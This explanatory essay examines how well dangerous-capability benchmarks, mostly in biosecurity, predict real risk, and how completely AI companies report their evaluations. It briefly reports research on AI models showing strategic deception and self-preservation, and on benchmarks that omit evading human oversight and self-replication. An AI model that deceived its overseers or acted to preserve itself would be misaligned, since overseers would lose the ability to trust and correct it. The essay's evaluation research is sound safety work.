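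Without special tools, 67.6% of the models' proposals scored above the average measured change, and 21.4% were in the top tenth, compared with about 10% for random choice. With biological design tools, the share in the top tenth rose to 23.5%. Wang and colleagues call this a severe latent threat. The results show that models choose single changes better than chance, but the average is easy to beat because most random changes to a protein achieve nothing useful. An attacker would also still have to produce the organism and use it, which is easy to forget when the result is called a "Biosecurity Risk Score".

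The same pressure affects whole fields. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 public benchmark questions with the EU AI Act's list of capabilities. Of the relevant questions, 61.6% concerned models' tendency to make things up, and none concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

Designers can still use convenient tests. Before looking for data, they can list the tasks that matter, then publish as much of the list as security allows, with the untested tasks marked. If DRYLAB-Bench included such a list, readers could see which harmful purposes the researchers had considered and dropped for lack of measurements.

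### The missing criterion

Evaluators cannot stage an epidemic to check whether a virology test predicts one, so they lack the direct evidence that employers get by comparing applicants' test scores with their later work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict success in a laboratory. In *2025 in Review*, SecureBio, which makes some of the most widely used tests, calls the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question.

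Criterion validity is at least as hard to establish for loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged whether each study measured the right property, whether it covered that property fully, and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory. They did not rate criterion validity, and it is hard to see what criterion they could have used.

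No study scored high on whether its results apply outside the laboratory, and Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to get a high score for the most dangerous properties. They rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. The models in the studies date from mid-2025 or earlier.

Evaluators have to rely on substitutes for the real outcome:

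| Substitute | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | That harm has happened | They are rare, and it is hard to tell whether AI made the difference |
| Harmless version of the task | Whether a person or model can do similar work | The real task may differ at the hardest point |
| Controlled trial | Whether access to a model causes more success | It is slow and covers one group of people and a few models |
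| Expert forecast | A rough estimate for things nobody can test | It may be too late by the time anyone can check it |

Incidents are the most direct evidence, but an absence of incidents is not very informative. If a model raised the annual chance of a catastrophic attack from 0.1% to 1%, ten years without an attack would still be about 90% likely, compared with about 99% without the model. Even an attack might be hard to interpret. SecureBio expects the first attackers helped by AI to be people who were almost capable already, which would make it difficult to prove that the model was decisive. Cyberattacks are much more common, so evaluators can learn more from them.

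A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes what a convincing biology trial would look like. Non-experts would get $50,000 each and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus in something like a garage laboratory. Half would have AI mentors and the other half would have only the internet. They would have to find a protocol, buy equipment and get past suppliers' checks by themselves. That would cover steps left out of the wet-lab trial, whose organisers provided an equipped laboratory. People could still disagree about the result, since the post leaves open whether drastic action would be justified if 5% of participants succeeded, or only if 50% did.

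Evaluators can't repeat such a trial for every new model, so SecureBio wants to find "correlates of uplift". The idea comes from vaccine research, where scientists use an easily measured immune response to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. Evaluators would study a trial's records to see where a model failed to help participants, then check whether a benchmark reveals the same weakness. If a newer model no longer has that weakness, it might help novices more. This seems the most promising way to get criterion evidence without repeating the trial for every model. With only a few trials, though, a benchmark could match their results by chance, so before each new trial, evaluators should name the benchmark they expect to match its results.

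Evaluators could also test expert forecasts against the results of harmless trials. The researchers who ran the wet-lab trial had planned for far more novices to finish than did, which suggests that informed people can misjudge even a harmless project. Experts who predict trial results accurately deserve more trust when they forecast catastrophes, though skill at one may not carry over to the other.

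### Failing a test and passing it

Like the virology quiz, most dangerous-capability tests are easier than the real project, so failing one is stronger evidence that a model lacks the capability than passing one is that the model has it. Planned Obsolescence calls this a "weird one-directionality".

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model could coach a novice through making a virus. Suppose also that 98% of models with that ability would pass an easy quiz, and so would 60% of models without it. On a hard test, such as the full trial with a harmless virus, 50% of models with the ability would pass and 1% of models without it would.

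| Test | Chance of the ability after a fail | Chance of the ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 1% | 29% |
| Easy quiz with poor prompting, so only 70% of able models pass | 16% | 23% |
| Hard test | 11% | 93% |

If a model fails an easy quiz, it almost certainly lacks the ability, but a pass is only weak evidence that it has it. Passing a hard test is strong evidence of the ability, while failing one says little about whether the model lacks it. An evaluator therefore needs both kinds of test to be able to both reassure and warn. Adding more easy quizzes is a poor substitute for a hard test, because models that pass one quiz will usually pass the others.

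The second row shows that a fail gives little reassurance if testers prompt the model badly, since it lowers the estimate only from 20% to 16%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests generally can't rule out a harmful capability.

How certain a developer needs to be depends on how bad each mistake would be. If clearing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as restricting a safe one, the developer should restrict the model whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about 1%. In the example, a model that fails the easy quiz still has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, so failing even a well-run quiz isn't quite enough by itself to clear it.

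In 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help with biological weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *System card*, 2025). Ho and Berg think this was largely justified, because the existing tests showed that the risk was plausible but not whether it was real.

Planned Obsolescence also warns that as models improve and pass each easy test, companies replace it with a slightly harder one. A dangerous model could eventually pass every available test while many decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions. The post recommends agreeing in advance on a test hard enough that passing it would justify action.

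### What company reports leave out

A developer's report should explain which results would have changed its conclusion. Stein-Perlman (2025) argues in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* that reports at the time mostly did not. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth, but OpenAI didn't explain why this fell short of the threshold. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold, but mostly didn't explain what the cut-offs on individual tests meant.

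Stein-Perlman also thinks the companies underestimated what their models could do. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind recalculated its result on an AI research test to allow several attempts, and the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. Stein-Perlman chose these examples because they were striking, and acknowledges that outsiders can't tell how typical they are.

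*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard with 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks, would expose many of these gaps. It says a report should name the threat model, give a sample question, describe the elicitation in detail, and specify which scores would rule a capability in or out. In one of its examples, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice troubleshooting test is strong evidence against expert-level ability, because novices with a science degree score 60%. A higher score is only minor evidence of expert-level ability.

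STREAM also calls for developers to state what evidence would have "falsified" their overall conclusion, and whether they registered this with someone credible beforehand. In another example, a company promises to move its model to a higher risk level if at least three of five conditions hold, one of which is a 30-percentage-point rise in novices' success rate. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could meet every criterion while describing a bad test, though readers would at least be able to see that the test was bad.

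In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard, which all three had helped write, to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published these reports before the standard existed. For 16 of the 23 criteria the paper summarises, at least one report partly met the criterion. No report met any of the other seven, which include giving example questions, fully describing elicitation and stating what would have falsified the conclusion.

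They also show how a missing detail can mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of SecureBio's virology test with one correct option per question. The recommended version, where a model has to pick every correct option, showed an improvement that the easier version had hidden, with o3 scoring 44% and o1 35%.

Companies have some good reasons to withhold details, since a sample question might help an attacker and elicitation methods can be commercially valuable. STREAM allows this if the company shares the details with an independent body that publicly vouches for them. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may also prefer to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a fixed rule. They suggest that it could still publish in advance an indicative set of results that would raise its estimate of the risk, and change its mind later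 if it explained why.

There appears to be no published STREAM grading of the 2026 reports, so it is hard to say how much reports have improved since then. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Companies differed a lot in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credited Anthropic with more than ten biological and chemical evaluations in July and DeepSeek with none. In November, the institute noted that Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 prioritised biology and didn't cover chemical risk.

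In April 2026, SecureBio, an outside group, spent about a week testing two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 with biological content filters off. The model outscored every human expert on knowledge tests, but its results on longer agent tasks were less conclusive. Readers can have more confidence in these scores because OpenAI didn't produce them, though they still need an explanation of what outscoring every expert implies for novices.

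A newer kind of argument compares a model with others from the same developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as less capable than the company's Opus and Mythos models and says it doesn't advance Anthropic's capability frontier. If a stronger model is already available with the same safeguards, this is a reasonable argument that the new one adds little risk. But the comparison can't show that either model is safe, and it has the usual drawback of a moving baseline, which STREAM calls "ratcheting".
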